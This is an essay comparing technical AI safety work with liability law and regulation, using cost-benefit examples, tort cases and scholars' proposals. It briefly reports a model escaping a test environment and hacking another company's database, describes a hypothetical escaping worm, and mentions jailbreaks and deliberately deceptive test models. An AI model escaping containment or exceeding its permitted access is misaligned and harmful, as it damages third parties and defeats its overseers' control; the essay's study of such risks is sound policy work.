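# Technical AI safety work and AI regulation: how liability, cheaper safeguards and concrete standards change the value of each

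## The two kinds of work and the question between them

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. People may misuse a system, for example by asking it to help with a weapon, or the system may pursue something its makers never intended. Two kinds of work address these dangers. Technical safety work is research and engineering that makes AI systems behave as intended or limits the harm they can do. Regulatory work is research, drafting, advocacy and enforcement aimed at the rules and incentives that developers face. Someone planning a career or allocating grants can put a given year or dollar into only one of the two, and what it achieves may depend a good deal on how much of the other kind already exists.

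### What each kind covers

Alignment, the most ambitious branch of technical safety work, aims to make a system try to do what its users and designers want, including when nobody is watching. Researchers can study failures of alignment by deliberately training a model to deceive and then testing which methods catch it. In a July 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky listed this among 39 projects he wanted to see happen. He co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI developer Anthropic.

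Work against misuse addresses a different worry, that the system will do exactly what a user with harmful aims asks. Karnofsky's list also includes an example of this work: classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs to stop "jailbreaks", prompts worded to get round the model's refusals. These classifiers are safeguards, meaning technical measures that lower the chance or size of harm from an AI system. Security that keeps an outsider from planting a hidden loyalty in a model during training is also a safeguard.

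Evaluation means testing what a system can do and how it tends to behave. Testing doesn't make a system safer by itself, but without it nobody knows whether the alignment training worked or whether the classifier works. Control means containing and monitoring an AI system in case it is not aligned.

Regulatory work is just as varied. Lawyers draft bills on mandatory testing, economists work out how an insurance requirement would affect small developers, campaigners persuade legislators to vote for either measure, and inspectors check whether developers comply.

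Some work does not fit neatly into either kind. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022), an essay for technically trained readers, describes engineering whose main benefit is helping rules succeed, such as software for auditing models or devices on chips that count the computation the chips perform. In the essay, one expert estimated that roughly 8 to 15 full-time equivalents were then doing such work with large-scale risks in mind. This work applies engineering to regulatory goals, and the argument that rules depend on technical measures is largely about work of this kind.

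### Before the harm, after it, or by promise

Rules and incentives reach developers by several routes, which differ in when they act and in who does the enforcing.

Advance regulation applies before any harm occurs. A government requires tests, audits or a licence, and an agency can fine a developer for skipping an audit even if nobody was hurt. Often the requirement is a standard, a written rule specific enough that someone can check compliance. Economists such as Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, call these policies "ex ante" and contrast them with "ex post" policies, which apply only after an accident.

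The chief ex post policy is liability, the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Whoever suffered the harm enforces it by suing. Under negligence, the defendant pays only if the harm came from a failure to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the defendant pays regardless. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives two examples of strict liability in *Your AI Breaks It?*: if rubble from a neighbour's dynamite hits you, or the neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour owes you compensation however careful he was. Weil wants courts and legislatures to treat the most advanced AI in much the same way.

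Liability can change a developer's conduct before any harm occurs because, as Weil (2024) points out in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the expectation of having to pay affects its decisions. Weil also proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, with coverage that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer that can neither find an insurer nor raise the capital to cover itself would not be allowed to deploy. This combines a duty to pay after harm with a condition to meet before deployment, and Weil calls it something of a hybrid.

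A voluntary commitment also acts before harm, but the developer that makes it can withdraw it. Usually no agency or court enforces the commitment, so enforcement depends on pressure from customers, staff, campaigners and the press. Karnofsky cites a precedent from farming, in which advocates funded by Open Philanthropy asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. Many companies agreed quickly, and those that broke the pledge faced more protests. He estimates adherence at "like 50%, maybe more", which looks better than having no pledge but worse than a law that inspectors enforce.

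### The safety tax

Developers would not need rules, lawsuits or protests to push them toward safety if it cost them nothing. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) gives two reasons why they underinvest in it: safety is expensive, and it is a common good. A company that lowers the risk of human extinction pays the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone else.

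The safety tax, or alignment tax, is what a developer gives up in money, speed or usefulness by making a system safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, trace the term to a 2019 piece by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and define it as the marginal cost of deploying an aligned system rather than an equivalent unaligned one. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* summarises Christiano's two ways of dealing with it. One is to get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce the tax, by making existing methods easier to align or advancing methods that are already easier to align. The first is mostly regulatory work and the second is mostly technical.

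The size of the tax is unsettled. On a forum for alignment research, markovial and Dakara describe two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as any other, so there is no reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its performance. They expect the actual tax to fall somewhere in between. *Safety tax functions*, an essay on the ratio of safety investment to capabilities investment, predicts a relatively easy time if the tax never exceeds 0.1%, and a need for "very serious coordination" if it reaches 1000x.

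Jensen and colleagues put the idea into a formula. In their model each developer buys computing power and splits it between performance and safety. The safety a developer achieves is

$$s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}$$

where $X_s$ is the computing power spent on safety, $p$ is the performance of the system, $A$ is how productive safety spending is, and $\alpha$ is how well safety scales with it. The quantity $s$ is an odds: $s = 9$ means nine chances in ten that this developer causes no disaster. The tax sits in $\theta$, the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by one percent. A high $\theta$ is a large tax. A $\theta$ near or below zero means little or none, as with self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are safe as well as capable.

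One of the paper's illustrations uses $\alpha = 0.5$. With that value and $\theta = 1$, a developer at $s = 9$ that doubles its system's performance without using more computing power for safety drops to $s = 4.5$, and its chance of avoiding disaster falls from 90% to about 82%. To get back to 90%, it has to quadruple the computing power it uses for safety. If $\theta$ were zero, it would need no extra computing power for safety. In these terms, much technical safety work is an attempt to raise $A$ or lower $\theta$, so that a developer needs less computing power to reach the same level of safety.

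### Which kind adds more now

Two kinds of work are complements if doing more of one makes additional work on the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes that additional work less valuable. In a vegetable garden, seed and water are complements because another can of water does more good when there is more seed in the ground. Rain and water from a hose are substitutes because another hour of watering adds almost nothing after a wet week.

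Technical and regulatory work could be related in either way, and possibly in each way at different times. Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* compares the cost of doing the same task with safe and unsafe systems. Its author thinks society has a good chance of coping with a 10% gap in efficiency but would probably not cope with a tenfold one. The author estimates that if unsafe systems made their users ten times as productive, those users' share of influence would grow by a factor of 30 to 1,000 in a decade, and even a very small amount of cheating would soon matter.

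Suppose those guesses are about right. While the gap is tenfold, another year of drafting rules achieves little, because the pressure to break them is overwhelming. Once engineers have narrowed the gap to 10%, rules need only put unsafe projects at a slight disadvantage, and the same year of drafting could decide the outcome. If engineers then close the gap entirely, rules matter much less, though they still matter somewhat, because "safe" in the essay means that the system serves its user, and some users are terrorists. Technical progress would therefore first raise the value of regulatory work and later lower it, so anyone choosing between the two has to judge how large the gap is now.

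The choice between technical safety work and regulation concerns the next unit of effort, such as one more researcher or one more million dollars. Knowing which kind of work matters more in total does not settle it, because adding to an essential kind of work may achieve little when there is already plenty of it and too little of the other. If the two are complements, a large stock of unused safety research is a reason to spend next on rules that would get it used, and a set of rules that nobody can carry out is a reason to spend next on engineering. If they are substitutes, a large stock of either is a reason to spend less on the other.

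### Three claims of mutual support, and the reply

Weil argues that liability creates demand for safeguards. Training and deploying an advanced model puts risks on people outside the company (a negative externality). Liability makes the company bear the cost, which gives it a reason to look for safeguards even where no regulator has asked for any. He thinks advance regulation is good at making companies adopt known practices but bad at making them search for new ones. Negligence has the same weakness, since a developer that follows established practice has already taken reasonable care, so only strict liability gives it an incentive to search. Weil was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who would use tort law (the law of civil wrongs, which covers liability suits) mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. The abstract that Harvard College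 (2026) published for his February 2026 talk still describes liability as the central pillar.

The second claim is that cheaper safeguards make standards easier to meet. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and says he is not a neutral party, argues that a company can invent measures cheap enough for its competitors to copy and for regulators to mandate. He does not think copying will be enough, and sees no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy. His argument depends on the size of the safety tax. A requirement that would take half of developers' computing budget will meet fierce opposition and much evasion, while one that would take a hundredth of it should meet less of both.

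The third claim is that technical measures make rules enforceable. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* argues that enforcing a rule means catching violators and then penalising or stopping them, in a way that governments will accept, without exposing commercial or military secrets and without enormous expense. According to the essay, no good enough methods exist for AI, so engineers have to build some. It compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which relies on a broad range of equipment to verify that countries comply with the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The essay adds that people who understand safety methods can turn them into technical standards, which laws can then refer to.

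The essay *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* challenges the preceding claims. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe for humanity. The essay starts from the premise that "safety research without regulation is optional": careful developers adopt the new safeguards and slow down, reckless ones ignore them and pull ahead, and the research may leave everyone worse off. Its author wants more money and people in lobbying, advocacy and policy work, at the expense of research budgets if need be. The author does not deny that safeguards work, and also treats research and policy as complements, since the essay's one good scenario combines strong research with strong policy. The disagreement with the other three claims is about how much research is worth while enforcement stays weak.

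## How a cheaper safeguard becomes a legal duty

Developers already face the law of negligence, so safety research is not entirely optional even without regulation. In a negligence case, a jury decides what a reasonably careful company would have done, based partly on what the precaution would have cost. A research group that makes a safeguard ten times cheaper can therefore change what every developer has to do to avoid liability, even if no legislature acts.

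### What an injured person has to prove

In the United States, judges have made most negligence law, case by case and state by state. A person who sues for negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

A defendant has a duty if the law required it to be careful towards the person harmed. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes a general duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk of physical injury or property damage, even without a contract. The duty is less certain when a third person misuses what the company made. Courts have ruled that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences, but a Florida court held that whoever keeps anthrax must guard against a thief using it to kill. Ramakrishnan cites both in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and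 thinks the anthrax case is the better guide to what a developer owes if someone steals a dangerous model.

Breach means that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Causation means that this failure, and not merely the defendant's product, caused the injury. If a developer skipped a round of safety testing and its model later gave someone harmful advice, the claimant must show that the testing would have prevented the injury. Damage means a kind of loss that the law compensates.

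*United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) was a dispute over a sunken barge. Judge Learned Hand wrote the opinion for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges tied outside it. Two men from a tug adjusted the *Anna C*'s mooring lines carelessly, and all six barges drifted down the river. A tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*, and it sank. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, who was employed to look after the barge, had gone ashore at five o'clock the previous afternoon and was still away 21 hours later.

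The barge's owner wanted compensation, and the court had to decide whether the owner had been careless too. Hand wrote that the care an owner must take depends on the probability that the barge breaks away ($P$), the size of the injury if it does ($L$) and the burden of adequate precautions ($B$). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

$$B < P \times L$$

Circumstances such as a threatening storm or a crowded harbour raise both the probability and the loss. The burden includes the bargee's lost freedom to go ashore as well as money, since Hand added that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours in a busy wartime harbour.

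The court also considered causation. A bargee on board could not have stopped the barges from drifting, because the tug's men would have ignored him, but he could have called for the pumps. The owner therefore recovered everything for the propeller damage but had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

For an AI developer, $B$ includes most of the safety tax, as well as what other people lose because of the precaution. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Refusing may prevent some self-harm, but it also leaves many people without information they need. He prefers negligence to strict liability largely because a jury can take that loss into account.

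### A $50 million example

Suppose a developer's system has a 2% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm, which is an expected loss of $1 million a year. A safeguard that would prevent 80% of such accidents is worth $0.8 million a year. If it costs $3 million a year to run, the company can leave it out without being negligent, and the victims bear the loss if an accident happens. If someone lowers the cost to $0.3 million, leaving it out becomes negligent, so the company now has a legal duty to use it even though the danger is the same.

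Other kinds of technical work can create a duty. Suppose better evaluations show that the yearly chance of an accident is 10%, not 2%. The expected loss is now $5 million and the safeguard is worth $4 million, so even the expensive version becomes mandatory.

This assumes that claimants can prove causation, which ordinarily means showing that it is more likely than not. If a safeguard stops 80% of accidents, each victim can show that it would probably have prevented theirs. Another safeguard might stop only 40% of accidents and cost $0.3 million. Because it is worth $0.4 million, omitting it is still careless. But there is only a 40% chance that it would have prevented any given victim's accident, so under the ordinary rule every claim fails. A developer could therefore leave out several such safeguards, each worth more than it costs, and pay no damages.

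Weil thinks the difficulty of proving causation will let many AI developers escape liability, since nobody can trace how a particular omission led to a particular output of an opaque model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the requirement to prove causation when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claimants. Where a manufacturer failed to warn of a danger, for example, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded the warning. A federal appeals court went further in *Zuchowicz* (1998), holding that if an act was wrongful because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. Ramakrishnan expects claimants with strong evidence of carelessness to get similar leeway against AI developers. That seems a fair reading of the older cases, but it is still a prediction. Relaxing the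 requirement also doesn't help victims who never find out that AI was involved, such as someone whose bank login a criminal stole with a model's help, an example Van der Merwe and colleagues give.

Suppose courts catch only one careless developer in four. Leaving out the safeguard then costs the developer a quarter of $1 million, or $0.25 million a year on average. The safeguard costs $0.3 million, so the developer saves money by leaving it out. If engineers halve that cost to $0.15 million, the developer saves money by adopting the safeguard, even though the courts are no better than before. The two kinds of work are complements here, because a purely self-interested developer would not spend even $0.15 million without liability, and liability this weak would not get it to spend $0.3 million.

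A new duty can take a long time to appear in a judgment. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, a claim can take several years or even decades to reach a final decision, and most viable claims settle before a court rules. Developers may respond sooner. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that matching or exceeding best practice gives them some protection, which makes the lawyer an ally of the safety team. It is hard for outsiders to know how much this argument influences AI companies.

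### Who would pay for the invention

The same example has an awkward consequence for whoever is supposed to invent the cheaper safeguard. In the table, courts make no mistakes, and a developer installs the safeguard only if omitting it would be negligent.

| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Installed? | Developer pays | Victims' expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | No | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
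| $0.6 million | Yes | $0.6 million | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |
| $0.3 million | Yes | $0.3 million | $0.2 million | $0.5 million |

The developer in the top row owes nothing. If it funds research that cuts the safeguard's cost to $0.3 million, its victims gain $0.8 million a year and it loses $0.3 million a year. A research project costing $1 million would repay society in two years but leave the developer that paid for it permanently worse off. These numbers illustrate Weil's complaint that negligence gives companies little reason to search for new safeguards. Under strict liability, the developer would already have been paying $1 million a year in damages, so the same invention would save it $0.5 million a year.

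The complaint doesn't apply to all research. A developer in the middle row already has to run the safeguard and saves $0.3 million a year by moving to the bottom row, so negligence does give companies a reason to make obligatory precautions cheaper. It doesn't reward the research that first makes a precaution obligatory, which in this example means bringing its cost below $0.8 million. It also doesn't reward research into the remaining $0.2 million of expected harm, because a careful developer doesn't pay for that harm.

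The result also rests on assumptions that may not hold in practice. One is that safety brings no reputational gain. Ramakrishnan cites several empirical studies in which the reputational harm from litigation deterred companies more than the money they stood to lose. A developer whose model causes a $50 million accident may lose customers whatever the jury decides, and that risk could easily justify spending $0.3 million a year. Another assumption is that courts are accurate. A careful developer will sometimes lose a case, or settle one it should have won, which gives it some reason to reduce harm beyond what the law requires.

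The inventor might also make money by charging competitors to use the safeguard. If five competitors would be negligent without it, each might pay a fee of nearly $0.5 million a year on top of the $0.3 million running cost. With a higher fee, the total burden would exceed the benefit, and omitting the safeguard would no longer be negligent. The inventor could therefore earn up to about $2.5 million a year, but only if it can keep competitors from copying the method, which is hard when anyone can reproduce the technique from a paper.

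Ramakrishnan observes that a company's records of its own risk testing can help claimants prove causation, and can expose the company to punitive damages by showing that it knew of the danger. Research on safeguards probably carries the same risk. If a developer builds a cheap safeguard, finds that it works and then doesn't use it, the records of that research would give claimants strong evidence.

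Unlike a developer, a university or non-profit never has to run the safeguard, so it loses nothing when the duty appears, and by publishing the method it raises the duty for every developer at once. Ramakrishnan worries that claimants will struggle to find expert witnesses, since many experts outside the companies used to work there, may still hold shares, or depend on the companies for access to models. A public paper that reports a safeguard's cost and success rate doesn't remove that problem, but it helps claimants by leaving less for a witness to establish. Funders therefore have a reason to pay outsiders to work on safeguards that are still somewhat too expensive to be obligatory, since developers have the least reason to pay for those themselves.

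### Custom, and the tugs without radios

A developer accused of omitting a safeguard will often answer that nobody else in the industry uses it either. The classic case against this defense is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another Second Circuit opinion by Hand. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. With one, the masters would have heard the weather reports and taken shelter, as other tugs did. Hand noted that only one line supplied its tugs with radios, but he held the owners liable anyway, because a receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new device.

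Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety customs, best practices or written standards as strong evidence of negligence. Following custom carries less weight as a defence. In *Carroll Towing* the Second Circuit suggested that custom might settle whether a bargee could be away at night. But it also cited an 1843 decision against the owners of a schooner that broke loose with nobody aboard, even though leaving ships empty was the custom in that harbour.

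The first few developers to adopt a safeguard change the legal position of the rest. Before anyone has adopted it, a claimant must persuade a jury that a developer should have used it by relying on the costs and risks alone. Once most leading developers use it, the claimant can also cite their practice as evidence.

Custom can also work against new safeguards. In *Torts and Innovation* (2008), the law professors Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein argue that courts' reliance on custom taxes innovators and subsidises those who copy conventional technology. For example, a developer might replace the industry's usual misuse filter with a new one that misses fewer attacks overall. If the new filter misses an attack that the old one would have caught, the victim's lawyer can argue that following custom would have prevented the harm. A competitor that kept the old filter has more accidents, but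 can defend itself each time by saying that it followed custom. By this argument, a developer that may already not want to invent a safeguard, for the reasons shown in the table above, also has a reason not to be the first to use one.

### The safer design

Someone injured by a product may be able to sue under product liability law, a separate body of law about defective goods. Whether AI models count as products is unsettled, though one court has treated a chatbot as a product. Courts in many states decide whether a design is defective by asking whether there was a "reasonable alternative design", meaning a safer version that the maker could have adopted at acceptable cost.

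California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, lists much the same factors as Hand's formula. Jurors consider how grave and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time of manufacture, and what that design's cost and other disadvantages would have been. But the burden of proof is different. Once the claimant has shown that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A published, inexpensive safeguard makes this much harder, because the company has to explain why it didn't use it.

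The test suits some safeguards better than others. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives its model, is plausibly part of the design. If it tells the model to please users at all costs, a claimant can propose a better one. Ramakrishnan finds the test harder to apply to the rest of the model, because training sets the model's internal numbers by automated trial and error and nobody designs them. If the system prompt was faultless but more testing would have revealed a harmful tendency in the model, the question is how much testing the developer should have done. Under negligence, jurors can consider that question directly instead of having to imagine an alternative design. Negligence also covers failures after release, such as not monitoring how people use the model.

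### When one developer's precaution counts against another

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could give more legal force to the precautions that careful developers take. Under one of his proposals, a developer that wrongfully caused a catastrophic harm would face extra penalties, or damages beyond the victims' losses, if it had omitted a concrete precaution that at least one comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the harm. The company's officers and directors could also have to pay personally.

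This would have applied to the tug owners of 1928, since one competing line supplied radios. It would also ease the problem with causation, because "plausibly" is a lower standard of proof than "more likely than not". Personal liability would apply to managers who might otherwise reason that a company can't pay out more than it owns.

The proposal adds a penalty to an existing wrong, so it would not turn every precaution that one company tries into a duty for all. If a rich developer runs the $3 million safeguard from the example, a poorer one that leaves it out but is otherwise careful has committed no wrong and faces no penalty. Lawyers would fight over which developers are comparable and what counts as a concrete precaution. Developers might also prefer that none of them be the first to adopt a safeguard, or keep their precautions secret so that nobody could hold a competitor to them.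 But a developer that has already paid for a safeguard would gain from publicising it, because its competitors would then have to pay for it too or risk the penalty. Ramakrishnan thinks the idea deserves consideration but doubts that any such change to liability would be enough without advance regulation.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, AI models being tested reached the systems of real organisations, in some cases because the developer had misconfigured the evaluation. Ramakrishnan discusses one incident from that year, in which an OpenAI model escaped a contained testing environment and hacked into another company's database.

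Product liability probably doesn't apply to such events, because it covers harm from products that a company sells or distributes, and a model being tested internally is neither sold nor distributed. Ramakrishnan finds the same gap when an insider steals a model from storage, when a spy intercepts one on its way to a government laboratory, and when a developer uses an unreleased model as its own sales agent. Courts could extend the law to cover these cases, but he warns of side effects. Because product liability applies to everyone in the chain of distribution, a hobbyist who built a free application on a free model might become liable for the model's defects. Negligence law doesn't need to be extended to cover these cases, since the general duty of care applies to anything a company does that foreseeably endangers others.

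A developer would find it hard to call these events unforeseeable. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical company whose researchers test a model's abilities by asking it to write a computer worm, which then escapes through a flaw in the containment and damages machines around the world. They thought the company might well be liable.

Breach looks fairly easy to show as well. Suppose a second engineer's check of the network settings costs $20,000 per evaluation and would prevent 80% of break-ins, and that without it there is a 1% chance of a break-in that does $5 million of damage. The check is then worth $40,000, twice its cost. These figures are invented, and a developer could object that sealing off a test makes it less realistic, which counts as part of the precaution's burden. Even so, the precaution costs little compared with the harm a capable hacking model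 can do. Causation should also be easier to show than usual if the developer kept logs of what the model did and a correct setting would have blocked the route it took.

The claim is most likely to fail because the law doesn't recognise the victim's loss. Destroyed data and disabled machines count, but Ramakrishnan considers a model that repeatedly enters a database without harming it, forcing the owner to spend heavily on investigating the intrusion and protecting itself. Tort law currently offers no compensation for that spending. He wants courts to create a new duty by borrowing from criminal computer-misuse law, under which such an intrusion could be an offence if a person committed it. Until they do, a developer could skip a $20,000 check, and another company could have to pay for the investigation when the developer's model enters its systems.

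## Whether liability can replace regulation

Weil proposes making developers pay even for the harm that remains after they have taken reasonable care. If he is right about how they would respond, developers would want safety research, and some of the effort spent drafting technical rules would do more good if it went into reforming liability.

### Weil's argument

The argument starts from the risk that developers impose on outsiders. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) distinguishes these people from users. A user harmed by a model can demand compensation or switch to a competitor, which gives the developer some reason to be careful. If a model steals a stranger's identity while carrying out a user's instructions, the stranger can't respond by switching to a competitor, because they aren't the developer's customer.

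Weil would use a tax to make polluters pay for climate change, because economists can estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, he thinks it is hard to estimate in advance how much risk a given training decision adds, but people will often be able to trace harm to a particular model and its developer. He would therefore make developers pay through the courts after the harm occurs.

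His next premise is that developers know more than any agency about how to make their systems safer. They might redesign a system, test it longer internally, or pay for more alignment research. A regulator has to choose among such measures in advance and keep its choices up to date. Under liability the developer chooses, so it can use a cheap filter without needing permission if the filter prevents as much harm as expensive retraining.

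Weil adds that liability requires less political agreement. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and a legislature has to take a side before it imposes costly rules. A liability statute depends less on the answer, because developers pay damages only if their models harm someone. People who think the danger is imaginary should therefore expect liability to cost developers little.

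This works only if the developer pays for the whole harm, which is why Weil wants strict liability. In the $50 million example, the research that makes the safeguard cheap is then worth $0.5 million a year to the developer, exactly what society gains from it. The incentive continues after the developer adopts the safeguard, because a second invention that halved the remaining $0.2 million of expected harm would be worth another $0.1 million a year.

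Even strict liability rewards the inventor only for its own savings. If five developers of the same size could copy the method, the industry and its victims would together gain $2.5 million a year, but only $500,000 of that would go to the inventor. A research programme costing $1 million a year would be worth having, but no single developer would pay for it. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, Weil accepts that liability alone doesn't solve this problem and suggests prizes, subsidies and direct government investment in safety research. On his account, liability could mean a regulator needn't choose safeguards, but somebody would still have to fund research whose results everyone can use.

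### How far negligence already reaches

American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as storing explosives in a populated area. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, judges consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care would reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. They rarely add to the list of such activities, and they usually decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable once it has sold the dangerous object. Weil would prefer legislatures to act, partly because developers could then know the liability rules before anyone has been hurt.

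Weil's case for the change depends on negligence being narrow. If the driver of a large SUV hits a pedestrian, he writes, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been enough. He expects courts to ask whether AI developers used established safety techniques, but not whether they should have built such a system at all.

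Ramakrishnan thinks this misreads the law. In a 2014 case, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or ought to know, is too harmful for anyone to take. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ball hit out of the ground, one judge wrote that a club shouldn't play somewhere if it can't do so without creating a substantial risk. On this view, a developer that told a jury nothing could have made its model safe would risk punitive damages for releasing it. Ramakrishnan looked for AI developers that had tried this defence after a model misbehaved dangerously and found none. The developers all argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

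These precedents suggest that courts can find a developer negligent for a reckless decision to release a system. But once a jury accepts that the release was reasonable, the developer isn't liable for the remaining harm, which is $0.2 million in the example.

Strict liability can also discourage developers from releasing models that would do more good than harm, a problem that negligence can avoid. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that finds flaws in software. Criminals would use it to do $10 million of damage, defenders would use it to prevent $30 million, and the developer would earn $5 million. Under strict liability the developer might have to pay for the $10 million and would receive nothing for the $30 million, so it would keep the model private. A jury in a negligence case could weigh the damage done against the damage prevented. Ramakrishnan gives a similar example without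 figures and expects such cases to become more common as powerful models spread.

Weil replies that governments should reward such benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes, and leave developers to pay for the harm. In this case a subsidy of a little over $5 million would be enough. But an official would have to estimate the benefits before paying the subsidy, which brings back some of the difficulty Weil hoped to avoid by not relying on regulators.

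### Shavell's four conditions

Economists compared liability with regulation long before either was applied to AI. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine which is better: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

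Weil is right that developers' knowledge is a reason to favour liability, but his opponents worry about how developers will use it. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare releasing AI models to an auction won by whoever most overestimates the prize. If liability deters developers in proportion to the risk they see, the companies most eager to release models will be those that most underestimate the risk. A rule that applies to every developer doesn't depend on each developer's own estimate of the risk.

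Lawsuits are less certain because some victims will never learn that AI was involved, and others will suffer losses too small and scattered to make suing practical. Election interference may not injure any particular person in a way that a court would compensate. Weil concedes that some chains of events are too long for any court to follow. If Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it, and OpenAI releases something dangerous in its hurry to stay ahead, nobody will be able to sue Meta.

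Weak enforcement can also make strict liability less effective than negligence at getting developers to install a known safeguard. Suppose again that only one victim in four recovers anything, so installing the safeguard saves a developer $250,000 a year under negligence. Under strict liability, the developer still pays for some of the remaining accidents, so the safeguard cuts its expected damages from $250,000 to $50,000, a saving of only $200,000. If the safeguard cost $220,000 a year, the developer would buy it under negligence but not under strict liability. However, victims might win more often under strict liability because they wouldn't have to prove carelessness. If a third of victims recovered, the saving would rise to about $267,000 and the developer would buy the safeguard.

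Weil's argument about administrative cost is reasonable. An inspectorate costs money every year, while courts act only after harm occurs, and under strict liability they don't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical industry. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld points to a larger expense, duplicate insurance. Many victims already have health or other insurance. If the company that injured them must also insure against the same injury, it passes the cost on in its prices, and people pay twice for the same protection. Geistfeld concludes that strict liability could leave people worse off even if it made AI somewhat safer.

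In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), regulators set imperfect rules because they don't know enough about the risk, and liability deters too little because some injurers escape suit or can't pay. Either policy can work better than the other, but using both is generally better than using one. For AI, this suggests using liability for harms that can be traced to a developer who can pay for them, such as fraud by an AI sales agent. For catastrophic risks, the main problem with liability is that the developer may be unable to pay.

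### When the harm exceeds what the developer owns

A court cannot collect more from a company than the company owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways of releasing a model. The first carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The second is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, either accident would cost the developer everything it owns, so it has no reason to prefer the safer release.

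He also gives figures for a developer that has $5 billion in assets and can choose among three levels of precaution. Its system could do $200 billion of harm. The last two columns below follow from his figures if we ignore the small effect of safety spending on the developer's assets.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected harm to everyone | Cost plus the developer's expected loss under strict liability |
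|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $0.4 billion | $205 million |

The comprehensive precautions are best for society, but a self-interested developer under strict liability chooses the basic ones, which leave the risk of catastrophe ten times as high.

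Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives here because a careful developer can hope to escape liability altogether, and so gains from every improvement that might persuade a jury. The table partly supports this. If courts accepted the advanced precautions as reasonable, the developer would pay $50 million for them and owe nothing, which is cheaper than any other choice. But the comprehensive precautions prevent far more harm than they cost, so an accurate court would require them. Meeting that standard costs $200 million, while taking only basic precautions and risking bankruptcy costs $60 million, so the developer would choose to be negligent. The most it stands to lose is a 2% chance of forfeiting $5 billion, so fear of being sued would never lead it to spend more than $100 million on safety, whichever liability rule applied.

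Safety research could change that result by making the comprehensive precautions cheaper. If they cost $50 million instead of $200 million, the developer would adopt them under either rule, even though its assets and the size of the possible catastrophe stayed the same. Cheaper safeguards benefit the public most when developers can't pay for the harm they might do, because liability then gives them the least incentive to spend on safety.

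### Paying for near misses

Weil's second reform would use punitive damages to deal with catastrophes that no company could pay for. Courts award these damages on top of compensation, mostly to punish malice or recklessness. Weil would have courts award them when an AI system did limited harm but could easily have done far more, so that the developer pays for the larger risk while it still has the money.

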